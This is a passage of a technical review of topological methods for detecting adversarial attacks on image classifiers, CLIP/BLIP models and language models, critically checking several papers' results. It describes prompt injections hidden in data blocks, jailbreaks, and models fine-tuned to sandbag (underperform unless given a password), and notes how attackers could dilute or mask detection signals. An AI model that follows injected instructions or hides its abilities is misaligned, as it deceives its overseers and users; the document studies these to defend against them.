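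Kumar and colleagues motivate the method by the continuity of strokes and loops in letters, but the loss compares whole images with one another and does not measure whether the hole in an "o" survives. The system computes no persistence diagrams after training.

A second autoencoder, the Reformer, adjusts the cleaned image to suit the classifier, and an auxiliary module gives the Reformer the first autoencoder's code. To make the system use this code, training starts with the Reformer's encoder frozen and later trains the parts together. All training uses unattacked images. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the stronger setting of each attack. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters.

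| Components in use | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | EMNIST, Carlini-Wagner | EMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 33.9% | 72.7% |
| Topological autoencoder | 48.5% | 27.7% | 86.8% |
| With Reformer | 67.9% | 49.2% | 89.5% |
| With auxiliary module | 72.4% | 63.9% | 82.8% |
| With staged training | 75.2% | 68.8% | 83.8% |

The full system recovered much of the accuracy lost to the Carlini-Wagner attack, although the topological autoencoder alone lowered accuracy further on EMNIST. On MNIST, PGD had a budget of only 0.01 and left the undefended classifier at 96.6% accuracy, so there was almost no lost accuracy to recover. The comparison does not include an autoencoder trained without the topological loss, so it cannot establish how much of the gain comes from topology. BPDA still succeeded against the full system in 81% of cases on MNIST and 84% on EMNIST.

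Kumar and colleagues also tested five text-recognition models against FAWA, an attack that hides its perturbation in a plausible watermark. They split words into single characters, cleaned each one without the Reformer, and reassembled the words. The attack's success rate fell from 99–100% to 44–88%, depending on the model. Character accuracy rose for all five models, for example from 48% to 71% for CRNN.

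Cleaning fails differently from detection. A cleaner changes every input and always passes an image on to the classifier, so when it fails, the classifier misreads a character without any warning. A cleaner has no false-positive rate, but it can lower accuracy for honest users on clean images. Kumar and colleagues report about 98% accuracy on clean MNIST images and a negligible loss from cleaning.

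A cleaner could serve as a detector if the system compared the classifier's answers before and after cleaning and flagged any change. Both answers are right on about 98% of clean MNIST images, so they could differ on at most about 4%, which limits the false-positive rate. The F1 scores under the strong Carlini-Wagner attack suggest that the answers would differ on roughly 70% of images or more. Kumar and colleagues report no detection rates, so this is an estimate, and it applies only to an attacker who ignores the cleaner.

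## Batch tests on models that match images with text

Image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP and Salesforce's BLIP compare a picture with sentences the user supplies and choose the one that fits best, instead of using a fixed list of classes. *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues, 2025) measures how attacks on these models disturb the arrangement of a whole batch of images, and builds a batch test from the result.

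### Changing the best match

CLIP and BLIP each contain two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a photograph x, the user writes one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model chooses the class j with the largest value of

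cos(I(x), T(tⱼ))

where I(x) is the embedding of the image, T(tⱼ) is the embedding of the sentence for class j, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model needs no training examples of the classes.

To change the answer, an attacker only has to make a wrong sentence score higher than the right one, so the altered image's embedding can lie almost anywhere on the wrong side of the boundary. The embeddings of clean dog photographs form a cluster, but an altered cat photograph that the model classifies as a dog may lie well outside it. Vu and colleagues' test relies on this difference.

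*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes perturbations that align an input with an unrelated target of another kind, such as an image with a text. They work on several models, including Amazon's Titan. An attack that moves each image close to a well-chosen target may disturb the arrangement of embeddings less than one that only maximises the model's error.

### Two topological losses

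Vu and colleagues treat the embeddings of all the images in a batch as one point cloud, X, and the embeddings of the sentences as another, T. They compute Vietoris-Rips persistence diagrams for both and compare them in two ways. The total-persistence loss compares the sums of the lifetimes:

Persᵢ(X) = Σ (d − b)^α, summed over all points (b, d) in the diagram Dᵢ(X)

L_TP(X, T) = Σᵢ |Persᵢ(X) − Persᵢ(T)|

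Here i is 0 for components, 1 for loops and so on, and α is the chosen power.

For a small example in the plane, let α = 1 and use ordinary distance instead of the cosine. The sentence for "cat" lies at (1, 1) and the one for "dog" at (5, 1), so the text cloud has a single finite H0 bar of length 4. Two cat images lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and two dog images at (5, 0) and (6, 0). An attacker then moves the second cat image so that "dog" becomes its nearest sentence.

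| Second cat image | H0 deaths of the image cloud | Total persistence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at (1, 0) | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Attacked, at (5, 3) | 1, 3, 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Attacked, at (5.5, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 5 | 6 | 2 |

None of these clouds has a loop, so the loss depends only on H0. The loss rises if the attacked image lands away from the dogs, but doesn't change if the image lands between them.

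When the attacker changes only images, the total persistence of the text, Persᵢ(T), is constant. The images almost certainly have the larger total persistence, because the image clouds in the experiments contain up to 10,000 points and the text cloud has only one for each class. The loss is then the total persistence of the images minus a constant, so it rises whenever the images spread out, whether or not they still match their sentences.

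The multi-scale-kernel loss compares individual features of the two diagrams. For diagrams D and E, the kernel is

k(D, E) = (1 / 8πσ) Σ [exp(−‖p − q‖² / 8σ) − exp(−‖p − q̄‖² / 8σ)]

where the sum covers every pair of a point p in D and a point q in E, and q̄ is the mirror image of q across the diagonal. The setting σ determines how close two features must be to count as similar. The subtracted term cancels the contribution of features with lifetimes near zero. The loss L_MK adds up the kernel values for components, loops and higher features.

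A kernel measures similarity, although Vu and colleagues describe both losses as measures of mismatch. In the example, with σ = 0.5, moving the cat image to (5, 3) raises the kernel loss from 0.094 to 0.131, because two image lifetimes (3 and 5) are now close to the text's lifetime of 4, where previously only one was. If the two sentences were only 1 apart, the same attack would lower the loss from 0.070 to 0.055. Whether the attack raises or lowers the loss therefore depends on how far apart the model places the sentences.

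### Replacing clean images with attacked ones

Vu and colleagues tested five versions of CLIP and three of BLIP on 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The CLIP versions differ mainly in their image encoders. Two are ResNets and three are vision transformers (ViT), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The BLIP versions all use the same type of vision transformer, ViT-B, but differ in their training data. One was trained on 14 million images, and the other two on 129 million with differently filtered captions.

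They attacked the images with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and kept only the attacked images that changed the model's answer. Starting from a clean set, they replaced a growing share of the images with their attacked versions and recomputed both losses. Each attacked image replaced its own original, so differences in subject matter cannot explain the changes in the losses.

The table counts combinations of model and attack at a budget of 4/255, using the trends Vu and colleagues listed in the preprint. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, BIM, APGD and AutoAttack.

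| Models and dataset | Combinations | Total-persistence loss | Kernel loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 25 | rose in 23, no steady trend in 2 | rose in 20, no steady trend in 5 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 25 | rose in 23, no steady trend in 2 | fell in 25 |
| BLIP, ImageNet | 15 | rose in 12, fell in 1, no steady trend in 2 | rose in 12, fell in 1, no steady trend in 2 |

Total persistence had no steady trend for CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10 under PGD and BIM. Its other exceptions all involved FGSM on ImageNet, where CLIP ResNet50, CLIP ViT-B/32 and two of the BLIP models showed no steady trend, and the loss fell for the third BLIP model. On CIFAR-10, the kernel loss also had no steady trend for ViT-B/32 under PGD and BIM, or for any of the three vision transformers under FGSM. In their appendix, Vu and colleagues name FGSM as the only attack that breaks the pattern, but the PGD and BIM results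 contradict this.

They suggest that because FGSM is a crude attack, it pushes images into new clusters instead of towards existing ones. A half-attacked batch would then have about twice as many clusters as a clean one, and so a high total persistence. As attacked images replace the remaining clean ones, the clean clusters would disappear and total persistence would fall again. This fits the peak they observed at intermediate shares of attacked images.

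The final version of the paper adds attacks on the text. Vu and colleagues gradually introduced misleading prompts for three CLIP models on ImageNet, and both losses again changed steadily. In an example from the poster, CLIP matched "A photo of an apple that resembles an aquarium fish" with "aquarium fish". Such prompts are also longer and more varied than ordinary class sentences, so a fair control would use harmless prompts of the same form, such as "A photo of an apple that resembles a red ball".

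These trends do not yet show that the loss can be used to detect attacks, because each curve measures the loss relative to its value for the same images before the attack, and a defender doesn't have those originals. A defender needs to know whether an attack changes the loss by more than it varies between clean batches. The experiments also lack a control with random noise of the same size as the attack.

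### The scattering hypothesis

Vu and colleagues explain the rise in total persistence by the adversarial scattering assumption. It holds that attacks leave the images more scattered because they are designed to change the best match, not to preserve the cluster structure of the new class. They tested the consequences of this assumption by simulating a Poisson cluster process, which assigns each class a corner of a simplex and generates points around it.

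Each point is a weighted average of the corners, with random weights from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution has one positive parameter per corner, and the largest belongs to the point's own class. If that parameter is a and all the parameters add up to A, the weight on the point's own corner has mean m = a/A and variance m(1 − m)/(A + 1). With ten classes, a = 11 and the other nine parameters equal to 1, the mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.012. Halving every parameter leaves the mean unchanged but raises the variance to 0.023, so the points scatter more widely.

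The simulations used 500 and 1,000 points in a 10-dimensional simplex. Points that were more scattered had a longer minimum spanning tree, whose length is the total persistence of H0 with power 1. The simulations therefore support the claim that scattering raises total persistence, but they cannot show that attacks cause scattering, because scattering is one of their assumptions.

To show that attacks cause scattering, Vu and colleagues fitted Dirichlet distributions to clean and attacked data from one class of CIFAR-10, using the largest CLIP model. The attacks were PGD and AutoAttack at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The clean data gave the most concentrated distribution, with the lowest variance, as the hypothesis predicts, but the test covered only one class and one model. In addition, a Dirichlet distribution describes class weights that add up to 1, whereas the losses use embeddings with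 several hundred coordinates. Vu and colleagues call both "logits", but scatter in one does not guarantee scatter in the other.

The experiments do not include a simpler measure of spread, such as the average distance from each image to the centre of its predicted class.

Loops were less useful than components. According to Vu and colleagues, a prominent loop appears between the clusters whether they are tight or loose, so it is little help in detecting an attack. That explanation is doubtful for the Vietoris-Rips complexes they use. When three tight clusters are equally far apart, triangles fill the gap between them almost as soon as edges surround it, so the loop has a very short lifetime. A prominent loop would appear if they built the complex from overlapping balls instead.

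### Maximum mean discrepancy

Vu and colleagues use a two-sample test to turn a topological measurement into a decision. The test assumes that two samples come from the same distribution and rejects that assumption if they differ too much. Here, one sample is a set of clean reference images and the other is the suspect batch.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference. It is the largest gap between the two samples' averages that any function from a certain family of smooth functions can produce. A kernel k defines the family, and the squared discrepancy between distributions P and Q is

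MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q, and E denotes the average. It is large when members of each sample resemble one another more than they resemble members of the other sample. For a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

With two samples of n points each, the usual estimate averages

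k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ)

over all pairs with i ≠ j. Take the numbers 0 and 1 as one sample, 2 and 3 as the other, and exp(−(x − y)²/2) as the kernel. The four terms are 0.607, 0.607, 0.011 and 0.607, so the estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.011 − 0.607, or about 0.60. If the second sample were also 0 and 1, the estimate would be zero.

The standard way to decide whether an estimate is large is to pool both samples, shuffle them into two new groups many times and recompute the estimate each time. The test flags the batch if the original estimate exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, so it wrongly flags 5% of clean batches. Its power is the share of adversarial batches it flags.

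Early uses of MMD failed to detect attacks. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced the failure to an overly simple kernel, its untuned settings, and dependence between the attacked images. If an attacker makes four adversarial images from one original, for example, the four resemble each other. Shuffling breaks up such groups, so the shuffled values no longer show how much a dependent sample varies by chance.

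Their alternative, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), uses the kernel

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) · s(x, y) + ε₀] · q(x, y)

where s measures the similarity of the two images in a late layer of the classifier, q measures the similarity of their pixels, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. The method tunes the kernel on part of the data to maximise the estimated power, and tests the rest. It replaces shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the estimate by random numbers that are themselves correlated, so that the simulated values allow for dependence.

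Gao and colleagues also built MMD tests from local intrinsic dimensionality and from Mahalanobis distances, the two established baselines in Goibert and colleagues' experiments. Both tests flagged far more than 5% of clean batches, so Gao and colleagues rejected them as invalid. They attributed the false alarms to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation.

### From the loss to a feature for each image

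An MMD kernel compares individual images, but the topological losses assign one number to a whole batch. Vu and colleagues therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image's embedding, which measures how the loss changes when the embedding moves slightly. They use this gradient vector as the image's topological feature.

For H0, this feature depends on the image's neighbours in the minimum spanning tree. With power 1, the gradient of the total persistence is the sum of unit vectors pointing away from those neighbours. With power 2, each unit vector is multiplied by twice the length of its edge. In the earlier example, the attacked cat image at (5, 3) has one neighbour, at (5, 0). Its gradient is (0, 1) with power 1 and (0, 6) with power 2, so only with power 2 does the gradient's size depend on how far the image lies from the others. The text affects the gradient for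 H0 only through a factor shared by every image, because the text's total persistence is constant.

The new kernel has the same form as SAMMD's:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) · τ(x, y) + ε₀] · ν(x, y)

Here ν measures the similarity of two image embeddings, and τ measures the similarity of their topological features. If ε₀ = 0.1, two images with identical embeddings have a kernel value of 1 when their topological features also match, but 0.28 when τ falls to 0.2. Vu and colleagues call the test TPSAMMD when the features come from total persistence and MKSAMMD when they come from the kernel loss.

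Unlike SAMMD's kernel, this one includes topological features and uses embeddings instead of pixels, so either change could explain an improvement over SAMMD. The paper does not report a test with ν alone, which would separate the two effects. MKSAMMD is a partial substitute for that test because it also replaces pixels with embeddings. It performed only about as well as SAMMD on ImageNet, which makes it more likely that total persistence contributed to TPSAMMD's gains.

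### The independence assumption

The basic MMD test assumes that the members of a sample are independent, but an image's topological feature depends on the other images in its point cloud. Vu and colleagues give an exact solution, which adds each image separately to a fixed set Z of held-out clean images and computes its gradient there. This requires a new Vietoris-Rips filtration for every image, which they considered too much computation. They instead add the whole batch to Z and compute all the gradients from one filtration.

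As a result, the images in a batch influence each other's features. Suppose Z consists of the clean images at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (6, 0), and an attacked image lies at (5, 3.5). Its nearest neighbour is 3.5 away, and with power 2 its gradient has length 7. Adding a second attacked image at (5, 3) reduces the distance to 0.5 and the length to 1. Attacked images that lie close together can therefore hide one another.

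Vu and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut does not ensure independence, but argue that the error is acceptable when Z is much larger than the batch. They used 1,000 held-out images with batches of 50 for the two CIFAR datasets, and 3,000 with batches of 100 for ImageNet, so the batch made up 3% to 5% of each point cloud. Their argument is plausible but unproven. The best evidence for it is that the measured false-positive rates of TPSAMMD and MKSAMMD stayed at or below about 5%.

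### Test power

Vu and colleagues ran each test 100 times, comparing clean images with a batch of only adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues had used batches of 500 images, but SAMMD already detected every attack at that size, so Vu and colleagues chose much smaller batches.

On CIFAR-10, SAMMD and both topological tests had nearly 100% power against many of the attacks, even at very small budgets. TPSAMMD had a slight advantage against PGD and AutoAttack. On ImageNet, which was harder, TPSAMMD did better than SAMMD and three other two-sample tests. The table shows TPSAMMD's reported gain over SAMMD against PGD.

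| Model | Gain at a budget of 1/255 | Gain at a budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| BLIP, 14 million training images | 1.5% | 0% |
| BLIP, 129 million training images | 16.7% | 0% |

The two zeros occur because both tests detected every batch. The other figures are probably relative gains, since a difference between two rates from 100 trials would be a whole number of percentage points. For example, an increase in power from 84% to 96% is a relative gain of 14.3%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A relative gain of 3.6%, such as from 84% to 87%, is a difference of 3 points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points.

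Vu and colleagues write that the advantage grows as the perturbation shrinks. The figures for BLIP support this, but the gain for CLIP ViT-B/32 was four times larger at the larger perturbation budget. *New approach detects adversarial attacks in multimodal AI systems* (2025), a press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where most of the researchers work, makes the stronger claim that the method "consistently and significantly outperformed existing defenses". The results on CIFAR-10 and the zeros for BLIP do not support "consistently". Bhattarai, Vu and Zollicoffer (2025) have since released the code under the paper's title, so other researchers can check the comparison.

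### What a flagged batch means

A flag means the batch differs from the clean reference set by more than chance would normally explain. It does not prove that the batch contains adversarial images, because a batch from a new camera, or from a user who only photographs birds, also comes from a different distribution. In the experiments, clean and attacked images came from the same dataset, which avoided this problem.

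The defender can hold the whole batch, inspect it, or pass it to a detector that checks images one at a time. The gradients could help rank the images for inspection, but Vu and colleagues report no detection rates for individual images.

Detection becomes much harder when only a few members of a batch are adversarial. If a share p of the batch comes from the attacker's distribution Q and the rest from the clean distribution P, then for a fixed kernel

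MMD²(P, batch) = p² · MMD²(P, Q)

Five adversarial images in a batch of 100 therefore produce only 1/400 of the signal of a fully adversarial batch. Random variation in the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of images, so if a fraction p of the images are adversarial, the defender needs about 1/p² times as many for the same statistical power. If 50 images are just enough when all of them are adversarial, about 5,000 are needed when a tenth are. If an attacker sends one image a day, it would be the only adversarial image in its batch of 50, and the signal would be 1/2,500 of its full strength.

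Gao and colleagues tested such mixtures with PGD images and batches of 500. SAMMD did much better than the other tests they compared, but the formula applies to it as well. Vu and colleagues measured their losses on mixed batches but compared test power only on fully adversarial batches, so their power figures apply to an attacker who supplies the entire batch, such as someone who contributes a poisoned dataset.

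## Experiments on language models under prompt injection and hidden triggers

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attackers usually add tokens, which makes clean and adversarial inputs harder to compare fairly than with images.

### Attacks without a distance budget

For images, the perturbation δ = x' − x is defined because both images have the same number of pixels and every pixel can change by a small amount. Two texts can differ in length, and in a prompt injection the attacker may add whole paragraphs. Tokens are also discrete, so "approve" cannot change by a small amount. The number of edited words is a poor measure of an edit's effect, because inserting "not" reverses a sentence, while replacing ten words with synonyms may leave its meaning intact.

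The stability theorem still applies to the model's activations, but without a budget ε, nothing limits how far they move. Injected instructions could therefore be easier to detect than faint image noise, since the attacker has to switch the model from one task to another. The remaining limits on the attacker are practical. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) notes that a poisoned document must rank well for the user's search, which may restrict how much unrelated text it can contain.

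### Attention maps in 2022

Some earlier work on adversarial text used BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify documents. Each layer of BERT has several attention heads, and each head computes how much weight every token gives to each token in the text. For a text of T tokens, these weights form a T × T table called an attention map, which defines a graph with tokens as nodes. *The Topological BERT* (2022) points out that an attack can change the length of a sentence, so the maps before and after may have different sizes, and one cannot subtract them without resizing one. Persistence diagrams can be compared even when they come from graphs of different sizes.

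The attention weight from token i to token j can differ from the weight from j to i, but a filtration needs one number for each pair. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024), which looks for security flaws in program code, takes the larger of the two. If "dog" gives "barks" a weight of 0.7 and "barks" gives "dog" 0.2, the edge between them has weight 0.7. The method then treats this number as a distance, so tokens with strong attention between them join last. Using one minus the weight as the distance would join them first and give a different persistence diagram for the same attention head.

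Even crude summaries of these graphs are informative. *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022) trained a logistic regression on only the numbers of components and loops, without identifying individual tokens. It performed about as well as conventional classification, and better than BERT at detecting spam and judging whether sentences are grammatical.

*The Topological BERT* converts each head's attention into a persistence image and classifies reviews as positive or negative. Only half of the attacks that fooled BERT also fooled the topological classifier, even though its attention graphs came from the fooled model. The reason is unclear, but the paper rules out both the large number of input images and the stability of persistence images as explanations.

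This comparison favours the topological classifier, because it counts only attacks that had already succeeded against BERT. But it suggests a simple detector that would flag any review on which the two classifiers disagree. With only two classes, this would catch about half of the successful attacks.

### The TaskTracker data

Fay and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) conducted the main study of larger language models. Their prompt-injection data come from TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues built to detect "task drift", in which a model departs from the user's instructions after reading outside text.

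Each TaskTracker input combines a task from the user, such as a question, with a data block, such as an encyclopedia passage. In a poisoned input, the data block also contains an instruction, often after a sentence that urges the model to follow it. The test set has 31,134 clean inputs and 31,134 poisoned ones. The injected instructions include coding tasks, harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

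In their main setup, Abdelnabi and colleagues wrap each input in a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. They then record the last token's activation vector at every layer, before the model writes anything. These vectors can reflect the whole input because the last token can attend to all the tokens before it.

Their own detector, which uses no topology, subtracts the vector for the user's task alone from the vector for the full input and gives the difference to a logistic regression. It therefore classifies one input at a time.

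### From thousands of prompts to one diagram

Fay and colleagues studied six open models from 2023 and 2024: Phi-3 with 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. For each layer examined, they drew 64 subsamples of clean activation vectors and 64 of poisoned ones, with 4,096 vectors in each subsample. They treated each subsample as a point cloud and computed its Vietoris-Rips diagram, which took about 37 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

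Many of the 41 statistics that summarise each diagram are correlated, so Fay and colleagues dropped any feature whose correlation with another retained feature exceeded 0.5. For Mistral 7B, this left four to nine features per layer. The mean H0 death came first in a large block of correlated features, so it was kept to represent the block. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that its high ranking in the later analysis therefore does not mean that components matter more than loops. The number of H0 bars also survived in every layer, although it should be the same for any cloud of 4,096 distinct points. A constant feature passes the filter because it correlates with no other feature, but it cannot help a classifier.

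A logistic regression trained on 70% of the 128 subsamples distinguished clean from poisoned subsamples in the remaining 30% with 100% accuracy, in every layer of every model.

### Topological compression

Fay and colleagues call the typical change under attack "topological compression". Components merge later, and the cloud has fewer loops, which appear later and last longer. "Compression" refers to the simpler diagram, even though the points themselves lie farther apart. The table shows how the loops in Mistral 7B changed from clean to poisoned inputs.

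| Layer | Mean birth of loops | Number of loops | Persistent entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | −4 | −0.02 |
| 8 | +0.03 | −119 | −0.15 |
| 16 | +0.24 | −155 | −0.19 |
| 24 | +0.57 | −154 | −0.21 |
| 32 | +14.7 | −166 | −0.22 |

The fall in the number of loops is the most informative of these changes. Doubling every distance in a cloud would double its births and deaths but leave the number of loops the same, so a uniform expansion cannot explain the fall. The lower entropy adds little information, because the entropy of n equal bars is ln n, which drops whenever n does. For example, a drop from 850 equal bars to 690 lowers the entropy by 0.21.

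Components merged later in all six models, but the changes in loops were less consistent. In the last layer of the smallest Phi-3 model, poisoned inputs produced 136 more loops than clean ones. In Llama 3 70B, the largest model, the number of loops rose in some layers and fell in others. In Mixtral, the remaining loops had shorter lifetimes in the last layer.

The pattern is also reversed in the first layer of Mistral 7B. *Topological Invariants for Data* (2025), the doctoral thesis of García-Redondo, one of the study's lead authors, includes this work and reports that the poisoned activations in that layer lie closer together than the clean ones. A detector that flags batches whose components merge late would therefore need recalibrating for each layer and model.

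Fay and colleagues also measured how the activations spread locally. They took the 30 nearest neighbours of an activation difference vector, found the direction in which these varied most, and divided the variance in all other directions by the variance in that one. Compared with clean inputs, this ratio was higher in the middle layers when the model obeyed or ignored an injected instruction, and lower when it refused. Some of the geometry may therefore reflect how the model responds to an attack, not just whether one is present.

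This local result needs further checking. Fay and colleagues chose 30 neighbours because it gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned inputs. They also split a mixed pool of these inputs into two random halves and found systematic differences between the halves. Two random halves of the same pool should not differ systematically, so this finding could point to a fault in the sampling, although they regard it as support for the measure.

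### How much the perfect score proves

The training and test subsamples cannot be independent. Drawing 64 subsamples of 4,096 from each class takes 262,144 draws, but the test set has only 31,134 inputs per class, so each activation appears about eight times on average. If the draws were random, two subsamples of the same class would share about 539 activations, or 13%. With about 45 training subsamples per class, roughly 99.8% of the activations in a test subsample would also occur in the training data.

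The classifier never receives individual activations, so it cannot memorise them, but its training and test examples are summaries of the same two pools. A perfect score shows that the pools differ by more than the random variation between subsamples, which is very small for averages over 4,096 points. The classifier may not work on prompts from another source.

In a smaller experiment, Fay and colleagues varied the size and number of subsamples for Mistral 7B. They still reached perfect classification in layers 16 and 32 with 30 subsamples of 100 activations per class. At that size, only about 7% of the activations in a test subsample would also occur in the training data, so overlap is unlikely to explain the result in those layers. Layer 1 was harder and needed more data.

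The comparison with linear methods has a different problem. The table shows test accuracy for Mistral 7B. Linear discriminant analysis, like logistic regression, separates the two classes with a flat boundary.

| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis, one activation | Logistic regression, one activation | Barcode statistics, 4,096 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
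| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fay and colleagues write that the barcode statistics generally outperform the linear methods, especially in early layers. But the scores are not comparable, because the linear methods classify single inputs and the topological classifier works on batches. From layer 8 onwards, linear discriminant analysis makes no errors on single inputs, so the topological classifier cannot be more accurate on these data.

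The weakest linear result was 62% accuracy, from logistic regression on layer 8 activations that a neural network had compressed to 128 numbers. On a balanced test set, this accuracy means that the share of inputs flagged is about 24 percentage points higher for poisoned inputs than for clean ones. In a batch of 4,096 independent inputs, chance typically moves the flagged share by less than one point, so counting flags would separate clean batches from fully poisoned ones almost perfectly.

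Abdelnabi and colleagues had also tested a linear detector under harder conditions, using jailbreaks and malicious instructions that were both absent from its training data. For Mistral 7B, the detector's AUC on single inputs was 0.70 in the first layer and between 0.984 and 0.999 in the other four layers reported. On a private dataset with longer documents, more languages and subtler injections, a version for the larger Phi-3 model reached an AUC of 0.934, or 0.989 after retraining. A comparable test of the barcode classifier would train it on one collection of prompts and test it on another.

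Fay and colleagues describe interpreting the differences in topology as "our ultimate goal". They value their classifier because they can examine which features its predictions depend on. They do not present it as a replacement for linear detectors, which they accept separate the two classes accurately. Later work describes the study differently. *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026), for example, calls the approach an "adversarial detection framework", which goes beyond what the experiments support.

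### Length, source and the extra task

The difference in shape might come from input length rather than the attack, since poisoned inputs contain additional text and tend to be longer. Abdelnabi and colleagues allowed for this by including longer, multi-paragraph texts from a different question-answering dataset, HotPotQA, in the test set. A detector that had learned to treat long inputs as poisoned would do badly on this test set.

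The barcode classifier lacks this safeguard because its training and test examples came from the same test set. According to TaskTracker's appendix, the clean inputs in that set came from HotPotQA, while most of the injected instructions were inserted into passages from another dataset, SQuAD. An overview table in the same paper lists both datasets as sources but does not divide them this way. If the appendix is correct, a batch classifier could succeed by recognising the source or length of the passages.

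The SQuAD portion has only 1,204 entries, so many poisoned inputs must share a passage. This repetition should pull the poisoned activations closer together, so it is a poor explanation for their greater spread. However, any consistent difference, in either direction, is enough for a perfect classification score.

The variety of the injected tasks may better explain the spread. The template prompts the model to list the requests it receives, and a poisoned input adds one from a collection of 6,250. Some clean inputs also contain a second task, but it is drawn from only 60 generic ones, such as summarising or translating. Suppose differences between the users' tasks put two activations 3 units apart, and differences between the injected tasks add 4 units in a perpendicular direction. The distance becomes 5, so components merge later. Equally varied harmless requests would have the same effect.

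One experiment with the linear detector shows how to test such explanations. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared injected questions with clean passages that worked the same questions into ordinary prose, using phrases such as "you may be wondering". On the smaller Phi-3 model, the AUC was close to chance in the first two layers tested (0.62 and 0.58) but at least 0.989 in the other three. The later layers therefore distinguish an instruction from a mention of the same question. Fay and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with persistence diagrams.

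Harmless inputs can also contain instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral to summarise 1,000 real chatbot conversations, and used a trained network to measure how far each input moved the model from the user's task. The average distance was 0.55 for ordinary clean inputs, 1.57 for poisoned ones and 1.15 for the conversations. The average for the conversations fell to 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any requests in them. A detector tested only on encyclopedia passages could therefore raise many false alarms on e-mails or chat logs.

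### Models that underperform without a password

For the second type of attack, Fay and colleagues changed the model itself. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on synthetic questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question appeared twice in training, once with a password and the correct answer, and once with no password and a wrong answer. The resulting models are "locked" by default and underperform, while the password "elicits" their real ability. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

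The barcode classifier again separated the two states perfectly, but the direction of the change differed between the two models. In Llama 3 8B, the locked state had fewer loops in every layer and they appeared later, as with prompt injection. In Mistral 7B, loops appeared earlier in the locked state, which is supposed to be the adversarial one, from layer 16 onwards. The difference was 14.6 units in layer 32. This weakens the claim that both types of attack share a topological signature.

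Every elicited prompt contains the password and no locked prompt does. The classifier may therefore detect the extra words rather than the model's underperformance. Running the same prompts through the original models, before fine-tuning, would test this.

The sample size is also unclear. The activations come from held-out questions, and the full collection has only 3,347 questions, too few for a cloud of 4,096 distinct prompts in either state. The clouds must have been smaller or contained repeated points.

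Even if these problems were solved, the method would be hard to use against a developer who hides a model's abilities. Training the classifier requires examples of the elicited state, and an outside evaluator would need the password to produce them. An evaluator who had the password could simply compare the model's answers with and without it.

### One input as a cloud of neurons

Fay and colleagues also analysed single inputs, using point clouds in the plane. Each point represents one neuron, and its coordinates are that neuron's activations in two layers. In Mistral 7B, a single prompt gives 4,096 points.

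For example, if four neurons have activations 0, 1, 2 and 3 in both layers, their points all lie on the line y = x and form no loop. If the activations are instead 0, 1, 0 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 0, 1 and 1 in the second, the points form the unit square from the earlier example, which has a loop. In real models, most points lie near the line, and loops come from neurons whose activations change between layers.

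The analysis used 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs. For neighbouring layers of Mistral 7B, the average total persistence of the loops was initially higher for clean inputs, but from around layer 12 it was higher for poisoned ones. Llama 3 8B showed a similar crossover at about layer 15 or later. In the smaller Phi-3 model, the clean average stayed higher throughout.

In a control, Fay and colleagues randomly reordered the neurons, and the difference disappeared. The effect therefore depends on how individual neurons change between layers, not only on the distribution of activations within each layer. It was also much weaker for layers ten apart than for layers one or three apart.

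These results compare class averages, and the study does not report how accurately the method classifies individual inputs. As with batch tests, averages over many inputs can differ clearly even when single inputs are almost impossible to tell apart, so it is still unclear whether the method can detect an individual attack.

Fay and colleagues suggest that a defender without labelled attacks could find the most informative layers by looking for those where a topological feature varies most across inputs. For the total persistence of loops, the rank correlation between this variance and the gap between the classes was 0.78 in Mistral 7B, 0.93 in Llama 3 8B and 0.50 in Phi-3. Part of the correlation is built in, because the gap itself adds to the variance. If a share p of the inputs is poisoned and the class averages differ by Δ, the gap contributes

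p(1 − p)Δ²

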